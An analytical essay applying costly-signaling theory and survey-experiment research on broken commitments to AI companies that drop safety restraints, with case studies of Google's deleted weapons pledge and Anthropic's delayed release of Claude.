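# When AI companies reverse their safety restraints: what the earlier restraint still shows

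## Costly signals and what it means to reverse one

In February 2025 Google removed a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons, from its published AI principles, as Love, Solon and Alba reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025). The principles dated from 2018, and while the passage stood, people outside the company could cite it as evidence that Google cared how its technology affected others.

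Other AI companies have also adopted restraints and later reversed them. A restraint is a limit that a company places on its own conduct for stated reasons of safety or ethics, such as refusing military work, delaying a release or promising to pause development. A reversal is any later act that removes or weakens the limit, makes it conditional or reinterprets it. After a reversal, the original restraint may be worth nothing as evidence, because the company was never serious. Or it may still be worth quite a lot, because the company lost money while the restraint lasted and no later announcement brings that money back. Economists and scholars of international relations have a theory of when an act reveals a motive, which helps in deciding between these answers in each case.

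### Why talk is not enough

A company's executives know why they adopted a restraint, but regulators, customers and rivals do not. Asking is little help, because sincere and insincere companies will both say that they care about safety. A sincere company values the restraint's purpose for its own sake, while an insincere one values only the trust that the restraint wins. Their statements are cheap talk, meaning that they cost the same whether or not they are true.

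Outsiders cannot easily verify a developer's claims by inspection. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can be used for harmless or harmful ends, and that disclosing the information needed to reassure outsiders may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. He also separates doubt about whether a developer's claim is true from doubt about whether it will stay true. An audit might resolve only the first doubt.

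Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gave the classic account of how an act can convince people when words cannot. He imagined an employer who, before hiring, can see applicants' education but not their ability. A less able (Group I) worker is worth 1 to the employer, and a more able (Group II) worker is worth 2. Reaching a level *y* of education costs a Group I worker *y*, counting effort as well as money, and costs a Group II worker half as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *t*, and 1 to everyone else. Group I workers will not get that education if 1 > 2 − *t*, and Group II workers will if 2 − *t*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *t* is between 1 and 2.

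If the threshold is 1.5, a Group I worker who studies ends up with 0.5, which is worse than the 1 they would get without studying. A Group II worker who studies ends up with 1.25, so only Group II workers study. The employer therefore judges each applicant correctly, even though schooling in this example doesn't make anyone more productive. If the threshold drops to 0.8, Group I workers study too, because they end up with 1.2 instead of 1, and the employer can no longer use education to tell the groups apart.

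According to Spence, a signal stays informative only if it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it is meant to show, so expense alone is not enough. For a company, let *c* be the value of the business that a restraint costs, *b* the value of the trust it wins, and *v* the value that a sincere company places on the restraint's purpose. An insincere company will adopt the restraint whenever *b* exceeds *c*, and a sincere one will adopt it whenever *b* + *v* exceeds *c*. The restraint therefore tells the two apart only when *c* is between *b* and *b* + *v*. Any company, sincere or not, would turn down a $10 million contract if doing so brought new customers and easier recruitment worth $50 million.

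Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, writes that a state's signal is credible only if it would be costly to a dishonest sender, and that it need not cost an honest one anything. For an AI company's restraint, it is therefore more useful to ask what it would have cost a company that only pretended to care about safety than to ask what it cost the company that adopted it. Critics often ask the second question.

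Job seekers in Spence's model enter the market rarely, so they have no reputation for honest signaling to protect, and the cost of the signal stands in for that reputation. AI companies do have such a reputation because they are prominent and make announcements often, and they lose some of it when they reverse a restraint.

### Four kinds of cost

Students in Spence's model bear the cost of their signal up front. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, contrasts that kind of signal with another. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilizing troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that will anger a domestic audience if the leader fails to follow through. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signaling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. Sinking costs shows what the sender wants,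 while tying hands changes what the sender will later find worth doing.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ in two respects: when the sender bears the cost, and whether the cost depends on the sender's later conduct. Two binary properties make four combinations, and the literature had named only two of them. Quek called the others installment costs and reducible costs. His example of an installment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's soil, which continues for years after construction. His example of a reducible cost is a program of bomb shelters. The shelters are expensive to build, but they make a war less costly, so a government that carries out its threat to fight recovers some of the expense.

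Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this scheme to AI companies in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* had already applied a signaling framework to AI developers in May 2023. CSET argued that because private firms lead much of AI innovation and their motives may differ from those of their home governments, governments need ways to read intentions as well as convey their own. It considered costly signals a neglected tool for both. The report's three case studies cover military AI, "democratic AI" and the release of large language models, the last of which includes Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude. The examples below come from CSET's list.

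| Kind of cost | When it falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At the time of the signal | No | Building facilities to test models |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only if the sender backs down | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Installment cost | Later, often in a stream | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible cost | At the time of the signal | Yes, the sender can earn it back | Investment in more interpretable models |

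CSET's headline definition is narrower than its table of mechanisms. It describes costly signals as statements or actions that bring a penalty if the sender backs down, which fits tied hands but not sunk costs. The sender bears a sunk cost whether or not it backs down, and this difference is what matters when interpreting a reversal.

CSET also warns that not every signal is intentional. A model delayed by an engineering problem can look, from outside, just like one delayed out of caution. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that commercial actors may think about the costs of signals differently than governments do.

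### What a reversal does to each

If a company builds a testing facility and later drops its testing policy, the money it spent is still evidence of what it was willing to pay at the time. But a sunk cost, as Fearon defines it, doesn't change the relative value of the sender's later options, so the spending never gave anyone much reason to expect the policy to last. Patell and Guest (2026) make this point in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that if the eventual gain is large enough, an aggressive state will accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept, wait, and then do as it likes. Yoder finds the same pattern in rising powers, which cooperate while they are weak, whatever they intend to do later. A young AI company trying to win over regulators and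 recruits is in a somewhat similar position, which is a reason to give less credit to restraints from its early years.

Tied hands work the other way round. They cost nothing until the company backs down, and a company that keeps its word never pays. A reversal is therefore the first real test of whether the hands were tied at all. If customers leave and staff resign, the penalty was real, and the company decided to bear it. If nothing much happens, the observers who gave the company credit for its commitment were probably giving credit for cheap talk. (Only probably: what matters for sincerity is the penalty the company expected when it made the commitment, and it may honestly have expected a backlash that never came.)

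These penalties may often be weak. A restraint is an assurance rather than a threat, and Yoder reviews experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all. But Takei, cited by Patell and Guest, concluded from a 2025 survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible. For a company, the penalty depends heavily on the audience. Shareholders may well welcome the end of a ban that was losing the company contracts.

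Most corporate restraints mainly impose installment costs, which are paid over time. A ban on military work forgoes another contract each year, and a delayed model forgoes another month of revenue. Quek distinguishes installment costs the sender can simply stop paying from those it cannot escape, such as the upkeep of a military base that would cost more to dismantle than to keep. Escapable costs may be believable only if the sender has also tied its hands. Nearly all company bans are escapable, since ending one can take no more than an edit to a web page. A company that reverses a ban cannot recover the installments it has already paid, but it avoids the rest. A ban that lasted seven years is therefore better evidence than one that lasted seven weeks, even if both were worded the same and ended the same way. Anyone who gave the company credit at the announcement for all the years to come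 has to take back part of it.

When a signal's costs are reducible, a company that reverses its commitment loses whatever it could still have recovered. For example, a company that promises to release no dangerous model without strong security, and builds that security two years early, has already paid part of the cost of keeping its promise. If it then drops the promise, it has spent money on security it did not need. Patell and Guest describe a purer version, an escrow in which the sender deposits assets, gets them back by honoring the commitment and loses them by breaking it. CSET's example of interpretable models fits less well, because a model whose workings engineers can understand may repay the investment through easier debugging whether or not the company keeps its promises. An insincere company would want that return too.

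Quek tested how observers respond to these costs in four experiments with 1,707 American adults, who judged whether one unnamed country would carry out a threat of war against another. Each participant read about a single kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, credibility was no higher at 2 than at 0, but much higher at 10. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both levels. A threat of war is very different from a corporate ban, but the result suggests that modest sacrifices do little to build trust. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both of Fearon's signals worked on them, though how well depended on each politician's foreign policy outlook.

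All of these models assume that the sender's motives stay fixed, which fits companies badly. The people in charge of a company change, and so do the aims of those who stay. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A company might have been sincere when it adopted a restraint and insincere by the time it reversed it. The reversal would then be good evidence about the leadership's present motives but poor evidence about its motives when the company adopted the restraint.

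### Promise, policy or forecast

How bad a reversal looks also depends on what kind of statement the company originally made. Google's heading used the words "will not pursue", which have three possible readings in ordinary English.

Google's words can be read as a promise, which gives other people a claim on the company's future conduct. The company wrongs them if it breaks that promise without a good excuse. The words can also be read as a statement of the rules Google currently follows. A company can change its rules without having said anything false, provided it follows them while they are in force and is open about the change. Or the words can be read as a forecast, the company's best guess about what it will choose to do. A failed forecast shows that the company misjudged itself or its circumstances, and it shows dishonesty only if the company knew better when it spoke.

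The three readings bind a company to very different degrees, because people punish broken promises, complain about changed policies and mostly overlook bad forecasts. Critics of Google read its restraint as a promise. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from a US privacy advocacy group, called the change a broken promise, and Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) also called the restraint a promise. A company in this position would prefer its restraint to be read as a policy, because then it has merely updated a document.

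A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, recommended the third reading for every AI lab. The commenter argued that unless someone could sue the lab or get a regulator to fine it, a commitment means only that the lab currently expects to want to keep it, so long as doing so is not hard or costly. This is a prudent default, though it leaves out the penalties that customers and employees can impose. Its supporters should also accept that if they treat every commitment as a forecast, they have no grounds to feel betrayed when a company drops one, and had little reason to admire the company for making it.

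Companies benefit from leaving it vague whether a restraint is a promise or a policy, because they can then earn the trust that comes with a promise and keep the freedom to change a policy. They also have a more respectable reason to avoid binding commitments. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) argues that states, contrary to decades of theory, avoid tying their hands, because a binding commitment could draw them into the wrong war. An AI company can make a similar argument. Its executives are writing rules for technology that does not exist yet, and a rule with no exit may one day require something that even its supporters no longer want.

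### The forms a reversal takes

Reversals like Google's are one of at least five kinds, and outsiders can see some kinds much more easily than others.

- Deletion: the company takes the text down. Anyone can compare the old version with the new one, provided somebody kept the old one. Love and colleagues relied on screenshots.
- Narrowing: the text stays but covers less. A ban on surveillance, say, becomes a ban on unlawful surveillance.
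- Adding a condition: the company will still hold back, but only if its rivals do, or only while some other circumstance lasts. An escape clause that was in the text from the start is a different matter. A company that invokes one is doing what it said it would do, and the time to object was when the clause appeared.
- Reinterpretation: no word changes, but the company now reads "weapon" or "unacceptable risk" so as to leave out the thing it wants to do.
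- Non-compliance: text and meaning both stand, and the company does otherwise. It skips a test or lets a deadline pass.

When a company deletes a restraint from its policy, critics can date the change and compare the two versions. They have nothing to quote if the company quietly reinterprets the policy instead, and outsiders may not be able to detect it if the company simply stops complying. If tied hands work through public anger, the company that is most open about changing course is punished most, so a company that wants to escape a restraint has some reason to leave the text alone. An unchanged policy page is therefore weaker evidence of a kept restraint than it seems. For the hidden cases, Brundage proposes a global system of rewards for whistleblowers who report false claims about AI safety, modeled on the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of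 financial fraud.

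## How far a reversal should lower trust

An observer who hears of a reversal already has some belief about the company's sincerity, formed partly by the original restraint. The discount is how much the reversal should lower that belief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how to calculate the discount from the observer's earlier belief.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 2:1 that a company is sincere mean that sincerity is twice as likely as insincerity, which is a probability of 67%. When the company does something, the observer multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio:

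new odds = old odds × (probability of the act if the company is sincere ÷ probability of the act if it is insincere)

If both kinds of company are equally likely to do something, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however dramatic the act is.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Observers begin with odds of 1:1 that a company is sincere. A sincere company adopts a certain restraint with probability 0.8, and an insincere one with probability 0.4. Because a sincere company is twice as likely to adopt the restraint, the odds rise to 2:1 when the company adopts it, and observers' belief in its sincerity rises from 50% to 67%.

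Two years later the company reverses. Suppose that, among companies that adopted the restraint, sincere ones reverse with probability 0.5 and insincere ones with probability 0.9. The odds that the company is sincere then fall from 2:1 to 10:9, or a probability of 53%. The table shows the results for two other pairs of probabilities, and for a company that has the same opportunity to reverse and doesn't take it.

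| Probability that a sincere company reverses | Probability that an insincere company reverses | Belief after a reversal | Belief if the company holds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 53% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% | 95% |

In the middle row, circumstances have changed so much that half the companies of each kind would drop the restraint, so observers learn nothing about a company's motives when it does. In the bottom row, sincere companies hardly ever reverse, so a reversal should lower trust by nearly 50 points.

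The last column is easy to forget. An observer who would trust a company less for reversing a restraint has to trust it more for keeping it, or else trust can only go down.

Belief that a company is sincere is 25% if it never adopted the restraint, because insincere companies were three times as likely to stay out (0.6) as sincere ones (0.2). For a company that adopted the restraint and then dropped it, belief is much higher, at 53%. It would fall below 25% only if insincere companies were more than six times as likely as sincere ones to reverse, as in the bottom row. Critics sometimes say that a company that reversed would have done better to promise nothing. That is a strong claim about sincerity, because it holds only if the ratio is above six.

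Most disagreement about a real case is probably about how likely a sincere company would have been to reverse. Someone who thinks a company that really cared would have kept the restraint despite almost any loss will put that probability near 0.1, while someone who thinks the restraint had stopped doing any good will put it much higher. If it is higher than the probability for an insincere company, the reversal should even raise belief in the company's sincerity, since a company attached to the restraint's purpose would be quicker to drop a rule that no longer served it. Bayes' rule can't settle which estimate is right, so observers need evidence about the circumstances of the reversal.

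### When everyone can see the exit

If an insincere company expects to be able to drop a restraint later with little penalty, the restraint is weaker evidence from the day the company announces it. The discussion so far has left out this possibility by treating the restraint as good evidence until the company dropped it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the trust a restraint wins is worth 100 to a company, and that keeping the restraint costs 10 a month. If an insincere company would have to keep it for 24 months, it would pay 240 for something worth 100, so it doesn't adopt the restraint. If it can leave after 6 months, it pays 60 and gains 40 overall. Insincere companies may then be as likely as sincere ones to adopt the restraint, say with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and belief that the company is sincere stays at 50%. The announcement is no evidence of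 sincerity, even before any company has reversed.

Any evidence now comes from how long the restraint lasts. After ten months, the restraint has cost the company more than the trust is worth, and an insincere company that planned ahead will have dropped it by then. Quek points out that an observer can take a sunk cost as given but has to judge installment costs by beliefs about the future. An observer who gave the company no credit at the announcement has none to take back later, but their belief that the company is sincere can still fall below its starting point. If a sincere company would reverse with probability 0.5 and an insincere one with probability 0.9, a reversal would lower that belief from 50% to 36%.

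Once observers see that any company could have adopted the restraint, they trust it less. Insincere companies then gain less by copying it, and some stop doing so. The likely outcome is that some insincere companies still copy the restraint and observers only partly trust it.

The example assumes the company has collected the whole 100 by the time it leaves. If trust instead brings in 5 a month for 20 months and stops when the company reverses, a company that leaves after 6 months has collected 30 and paid 60. Each month costs 10 and brings in at most 5, so copying loses money however long it lasts.

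Much therefore depends on early benefits, meaning gains from trust that a company receives before it reverses and keeps afterward. A researcher who joined an AI company because of a safety pledge can resign when the company drops it, but the company keeps the models the researcher helped to train. Goodwill among legislators also brings an early benefit if it led them to put off a law for two years, because the reversal cannot undo that delay. Other benefits end with the restraint, such as the premium a cautious customer pays each month for a supplier it trusts.

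The early benefits of a restraint are largest when a company is hiring fast, raising money or facing new legislation. This is another reason to give less credit to restraints from a company's early years. These benefits don't prove bad faith, since sincere companies also hire and raise money, and have good reason to mention their principles when they do.

### The past act and the next promise

People who say they no longer trust a company after a reversal may mean that its earlier restraint was a sham, that they won't rely on its next promise, or that they have stopped believing the whole industry. These are separate questions, and a single reversal can justify lowering trust a lot in one case and hardly at all in another.

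What the company did in the past is the hardest of these to discount, because the company really did bear the cost. Suppose a restraint cost 60 and won trust worth 50. A company that knew this when it adopted the restraint must have valued the restraint's purpose at 10 or more. Later the cost rises to 200, the trust is still worth 50, and the company drops the restraint. Observers now also know that it valued the purpose at less than 150. The reversal doesn't cancel the earlier evidence, because a company can sincerely value a purpose and still give it up when the cost rises far enough. Together, the two decisions show that the company valued the purpose at somewhere between 10 and 150.

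A reversal can give observers good reason to rely less on a company's next promise even if it shows nothing about motives, because it is evidence of how often companies in this position give way. Take the case in which sincere and insincere companies both reverse with probability 0.5, so that belief in sincerity stays at 67%. The 0.5 may itself be an average. Observers might think it equally likely that the pressure on such restraints is mild, so that 20% of them fail, or severe, so that 80% fail. After one reversal, they should raise the probability of severe pressure from 50% to 80%, and their forecast that the next restraint will fail from 50% to 68%.

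The same reasoning applies to other companies to the extent that they face the same pressure. If a company drops a restraint because a competitor was taking its customers, other companies with that competitor are likely to do the same, so their promises deserve less trust. If it drops the restraint because a new owner took over, trust in its rivals' promises should fall little or not at all. A rival that keeps its own restraint after others have dropped theirs may even deserve more trust, because it now loses more business by keeping it.

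### What reputation models add

Economists have studied how an actor without scruples behaves when it knows that others are watching its record. *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, by David Kreps and Robert Wilson (1982), and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1982), both consider a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a competitor decides whether to open. A price war would cost the store more than sharing that town's market, so an ordinary store would rather share. But competitors think there is a small chance that this store is the kind that always fights.

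Because of that small chance, the ordinary store fights in the early towns as a tough store would, since a single price war protects its profits in all the towns still to come. In Kreps and Wilson's version, a competitor gains *b* if it opens unopposed and loses 1 − *b* if the store fights. With *n* towns left, the competitor stays out if the probability that the store is tough exceeds *b* to the power *n*. If *b* is one half, a 1% chance of toughness is enough to keep every competitor out until only six towns are left. After that, the ordinary store begins to give in some of the time, and it loses its reputation for toughness the first time it does.

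An insincere AI company could show restraint while it still has a lot of trust to gain, as Yoder's rising powers do, so a long clean record from those years is weaker evidence than it looks. Its behavior becomes useful evidence when the remaining value of trust is small compared with the gain from reversing. That could happen because the company no longer depends on goodwill, or because one contract or model has become extremely valuable.

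The sudden collapse of trust applies less well to AI companies. The tough store never gives in, so giving in proves that a store isn't tough. In the worked example, this would mean setting the probability that a sincere company reverses to zero. But real companies that care about a restraint's purpose do sometimes reverse, so a single reversal should seldom reduce belief in a company's sincerity to zero.

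In Phelan's *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (2006), citizens decide how much of their income to expose to a government that may be trustworthy or opportunistic, and one type can replace the other without their seeing it. An opportunistic government behaves well for a while, then at some unpredictable moment seizes the income they have exposed. Trust drops at once and recovers only gradually, as citizens come to think it more likely that a better government has taken over. Phelan had poorer countries in mind, but the model fits changes of leadership at a company fairly well. Such changes give observers a reason to let trust recover with time after a reversal, and a reason not to treat a good record under earlier executives as a guarantee.

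### How people react to reversals

Experiments can measure how much a reversal actually lowers trust, as distinct from how much it should. Political scientists have run most of these experiments with hypothetical presidents. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to compare a US president who stayed out of a foreign conflict with one who threatened to intervene and then backed down. Approval was 16 percentage points lower for the president who backed down, and 72% of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another.

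The reason for a reversal matters a good deal. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) added a case in which a president backed down after receiving new information. Approval was 39% for that president and 33% for one who had stayed out all along. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is safe to conclude that the explanation removed the penalty for backing down, but not that it made backing down more popular than staying out.

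A company that drops a ban, though, is breaking an assurance rather than backing down from a threat. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested broken assurances alongside the usual case of abandoned threats. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of six versions of a story in which one country invades another.

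| What the president said and did | Approval | Approval when the president had new information |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, and stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| Threatened force, then backed down | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened force, and used it | 53% | not tested |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 51% |

Levy and colleagues isolated the penalty for inconsistency by comparing presidents who took the same final action. The penalty was 22 points for breaking a threat and 12 for breaking a promise to stay out. New information turned the penalty for breaking a threat into a gain of 14 points and reduced the other to a statistically insignificant 2.

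They also asked about the president's competence, the country's reputation, and whether other countries would believe the president in future. After a broken promise to stay out, the share who called the president incompetent rose by only 8 points, and concern for the country's reputation barely changed. But the share who thought other countries were unlikely to believe future threats and promises rose by more than 30 points, and new information reduced this only modestly. So respondents judged the past act separately from future promises, and many forgave the president while still expecting other countries to believe the president less.

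It is unclear why the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is smaller. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now". Respondents were also more likely to assume, without being told, that a president who broke such a promise had learned something new.

Two other experiments qualify these results. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that both supporters and opponents of Donald Trump penalized him for backing down, and that a justification reduced the penalty. *Public Support for Economic and Military Coercion and Audience Costs* describes a survey of 657 US adults about a president who threatened either sanctions or military action. On a scale from 0 to 10, backing down from sanctions cut average approval from 7.20 to 3.80, while backing down from military action cut it only from 6.04 to 4.82. When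 the crisis posed no threat to the United States, respondents did not punish a president for abandoning a military threat, because they had never much wanted military action and cared more about getting the policy they preferred than about consistency.

These presidents changed course on strategy. AI companies often present their restraints as matters of ethics, which seems to make a reversal more damaging to them. Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt ran 15 studies with nearly 6,000 participants for *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (2017). In one, described in Fradera's *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (2018), nearly 800 people read a story about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage and later switched. In some versions the politician had first defended the position as a matter of justice,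 and in others on practical grounds such as the cost of changing the system.

Participants rated leaders who had started from a moral position as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support after the switch. Even people who agreed with the new position saw hypocrisy, though slightly less. The effect was modest and did not appear in some of the 15 studies. It did appear in business settings, including one about a manager deciding whether to use an environmentally friendly supply system. According to Medical Xpress (2017), leaders did not lose support if they attributed the change to a transforming experience or to external forces beyond their control. A company that blames its competitors for a reversal is attributing it to external forces.

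Part of the reaction may be surprise. Research by Jacob Teeny, Jaroth Lanzalotta and Richard Petty, which Kellogg Insight described in *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023), found that people judge moral reversals harshly partly because they do not expect them. By Bayes' rule, surprise alone is no reason to doubt a company's sincerity. If only 5% of sincere companies and 5% of insincere ones would ever drop a certain restraint, a reversal would be very surprising but would not be evidence of whether the company was sincere.

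Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, offer an explanation closer to signaling theory. They argue that people resent hypocrites more for getting credit through a false signal of virtue than for the inconsistency itself. In the first of their five studies, 619 people read stories about misconduct such as doping or cheating in an exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they had no direct information about the character's behavior. In later studies, participants judged a hypocrite more harshly than someone who lied outright about his conduct. For example, they thought worse of a character who condemned illegal downloading and did it anyway than of one who falsely denied doing it.

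The fourth study, the most useful for thinking about companies, included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. The Association for Psychological Science reported in *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* that participants thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not help. If the same holds for companies, one that said from the start that it might not keep to its restraint should lose less trust for dropping it, but a general admission that it has failings would not have the same effect.

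However, people can also penalize candor. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert et al., 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 people, comparing speakers who called lying always wrong with speakers who called it sometimes acceptable. Participants penalized speakers who said lying was sometimes acceptable and acted accordingly more than speakers who said it was always wrong and then lied. An AI company choosing between a flat ban and a ban with stated exceptions may face the same incentive to overpromise.

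### From presidents to companies

*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) comes closest to the case of a company that profits from a good deed. In one experiment, 601 Americans read about a resort owner who cared only about making money. In one version he spent $20,000 cleaning up a nearby beach and advertised it, in another he cleaned it and told hardly anyone, and in a third he renovated the resort's kitchen and pool area instead. The resort took $300,000 in bookings in all three versions. On a nine-point scale, participants rated his morality at 6.53 when he advertised the cleanup, 6.98 when he kept it quiet and 7.15 when he renovated the resort instead.

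The differences are fairly small (0.25 and 0.35 of a standard deviation), but ratings of how deceptive he was differed far more, at 5.34, 3.63 and 3.11. From six experiments with 4,732 people, Hafenbrädl concludes that people reserve praise and trust for those who give something up to earn them, and resent anyone who gets them without doing so. This reaction is very close to resentment of early benefits. The public may therefore rank a company that adopted a restraint for gain below one that never had a restraint, although the same ranking needed rather extreme probabilities in the worked example.

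Participants in that experiment knew the owner's motive because the story stated it, but people judging a real company have to guess. The findings about new information have the same problem. In the survey experiments, respondents read as fact that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with the decision. When an AI company reverses, it usually supplies the new information itself and stands to profit if people accept it. An explanation therefore probably does less to remove the penalty for companies than it did for these presidents, unless outsiders confirm it.

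The audience is also different. Most of the participants were ordinary Americans who judged a stranger within minutes of reading about him, and nothing depended on their answers. A regulator, a large customer or a researcher with a job offer has more at stake and will look more closely. Some of them will also have disliked the restraint from the start. A defense official who wanted to buy a company's models is like the respondents who never wanted the war, and is unlikely to punish the company for making them available.

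Historians have had trouble finding the penalty in real crises. Quek cites a study by Marc Trachtenberg of a dozen confrontations between great powers, which found little evidence that fear of a domestic backlash was crucial in any of them. This may be because leaders avoid threats they would be punished for dropping, so large penalties are rarely observed. Companies can likewise word their commitments to avoid such penalties.

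*Moral cleansing as hypocrisy* (O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, 2020) cites studies in which organizations that people saw as hypocritical lost reputation and stock value. But stock price is a poor measure of lost trust when a company ends a restraint that had been costing it sales, because the price can rise even if most of the public feels deceived.

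## Models held back from release

In the spring of 2022 Anthropic, a startup that former OpenAI employees had founded the year before, trained a chatbot and decided not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic did not release its own chatbot, Claude, until March 2023. Unlike a company that bans weapons work, a company that holds back a model usually expects to release it eventually. The release is a reversal only if the company had said it was waiting for some condition and then released the model before that condition was met.

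### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic explained the delay in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay on its website. The company had preferred to use Claude for safety research, and was deploying it now that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave a fuller reason on a podcast in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time for safety work. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", and NDTV reported that Anthropic lost its lead in the market as a result.

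CSET had already treated the delay as a costly signal in a 2023 report. It argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off elsewhere. Helen Toner, one of the report's three authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was comparing her own company unfavorably with a competitor.

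CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost, but only part of it was escapable in Quek's sense. Anthropic could stop losing new sales at any time by releasing Claude, but it couldn't win back the people who had meanwhile got used to ChatGPT, so it went on losing revenue from them long after the delay ended.

When Anthropic decided to hold back its model in mid-2022, it may have expected to lose less than Amodei's phrase suggests, because hardly anyone then expected a chatbot to become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview". By December the value of the market was obvious, and Anthropic still waited more than three months. But the race it had hoped not to start was already under way, so its stated reason for waiting had mostly lapsed. Anthropic probably didn't know how much it was giving up when that reason was strongest.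 Part of the later wait may have been the time a small company needed to build a product.

A different fact makes the delay better evidence. CSET noted that Anthropic had buried its explanation in the middle of a long document, where few people noticed it. A restraint that few people notice wins little trust, so even a modest expected loss is hard to explain as an investment in reputation. (The exception is the small circle of safety-minded investors and recruits who knew about the model early, and whose good opinion was worth a lot to a young company.)

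Some observers suspect that OpenAI heard about Claude in 2022 and released ChatGPT sooner as a result. If so, Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude failed to prevent a race and may have given a less cautious rival the lead. That would be a reason to doubt Anthropic's judgment, but not its motive for waiting.

### The disputed frontier undertaking

In *Core Views*, Anthropic also wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This sentence led to a long argument about what Anthropic had promised. On its face, it states a preference and explains a publication policy. It doesn't mention which models Anthropic would sell.

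Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic, and Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, say they came away from conversations with Amodei believing that the company would not advance the frontier, the highest level of ability that any model has reached. As Branwen understood the plan, Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but sell access only to second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to advance the frontier before catching up. Others reported hearing much the same from Anthropic employees, whom they declined to name.

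The first two public versions of Claude fitted that description. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as setting new industry benchmarks. Critics accused the company of breaking its word. According to them, Anthropic managers replied that there might have been a vibe, but that they had never heard of any such commitment.

Anthropic's defenders argued that Claude 3 barely advanced the frontier. Except on a test of graduate-level science questions, it did little better than OpenAI's year-old GPT-4, and it did worse than a later version of GPT-4 on some measures. The defenders also argued that critics had inferred a firm promise from one line in an essay and some impressions from conversations, and that anyone who formed strong expectations on so little had only themselves to blame. The critics replied that it would be strange for so many people to pick up the same misunderstanding,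 over several years and from different employees, when it happened to benefit Anthropic. They also thought that a company that learns its supporters have misunderstood it should correct them publicly.

Anthropic probably did give some assurance, as its critics say, because independent listeners described it in similar terms. But its defenders are probably right that it was closer to a forecast or a current policy than to a promise. A spoken assurance can attract an investor or a recruit as effectively as a written pledge, and it leaves critics with no text to check against when the company changes course. Assurances that a lab won't put in writing are therefore almost no reason to trust it.

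The first defense also stopped working. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model whose abilities it considered too dangerous for general release. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. By then Anthropic had spent some time doing what Moskovitz and Branwen understood Amodei to rule out, whatever he actually told them.

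Anthropic's delay in 2022 still shows that its leaders then cared more about avoiding a race than about the loss they expected from waiting, after subtracting any trust they hoped to gain. The company's later models suggest that it cared less about avoiding a race than about a leading position once that position was worth many billions of dollars. Both choices are consistent with a wide range of motives, and the delay is poor evidence of what the company would give up now to avoid a race.

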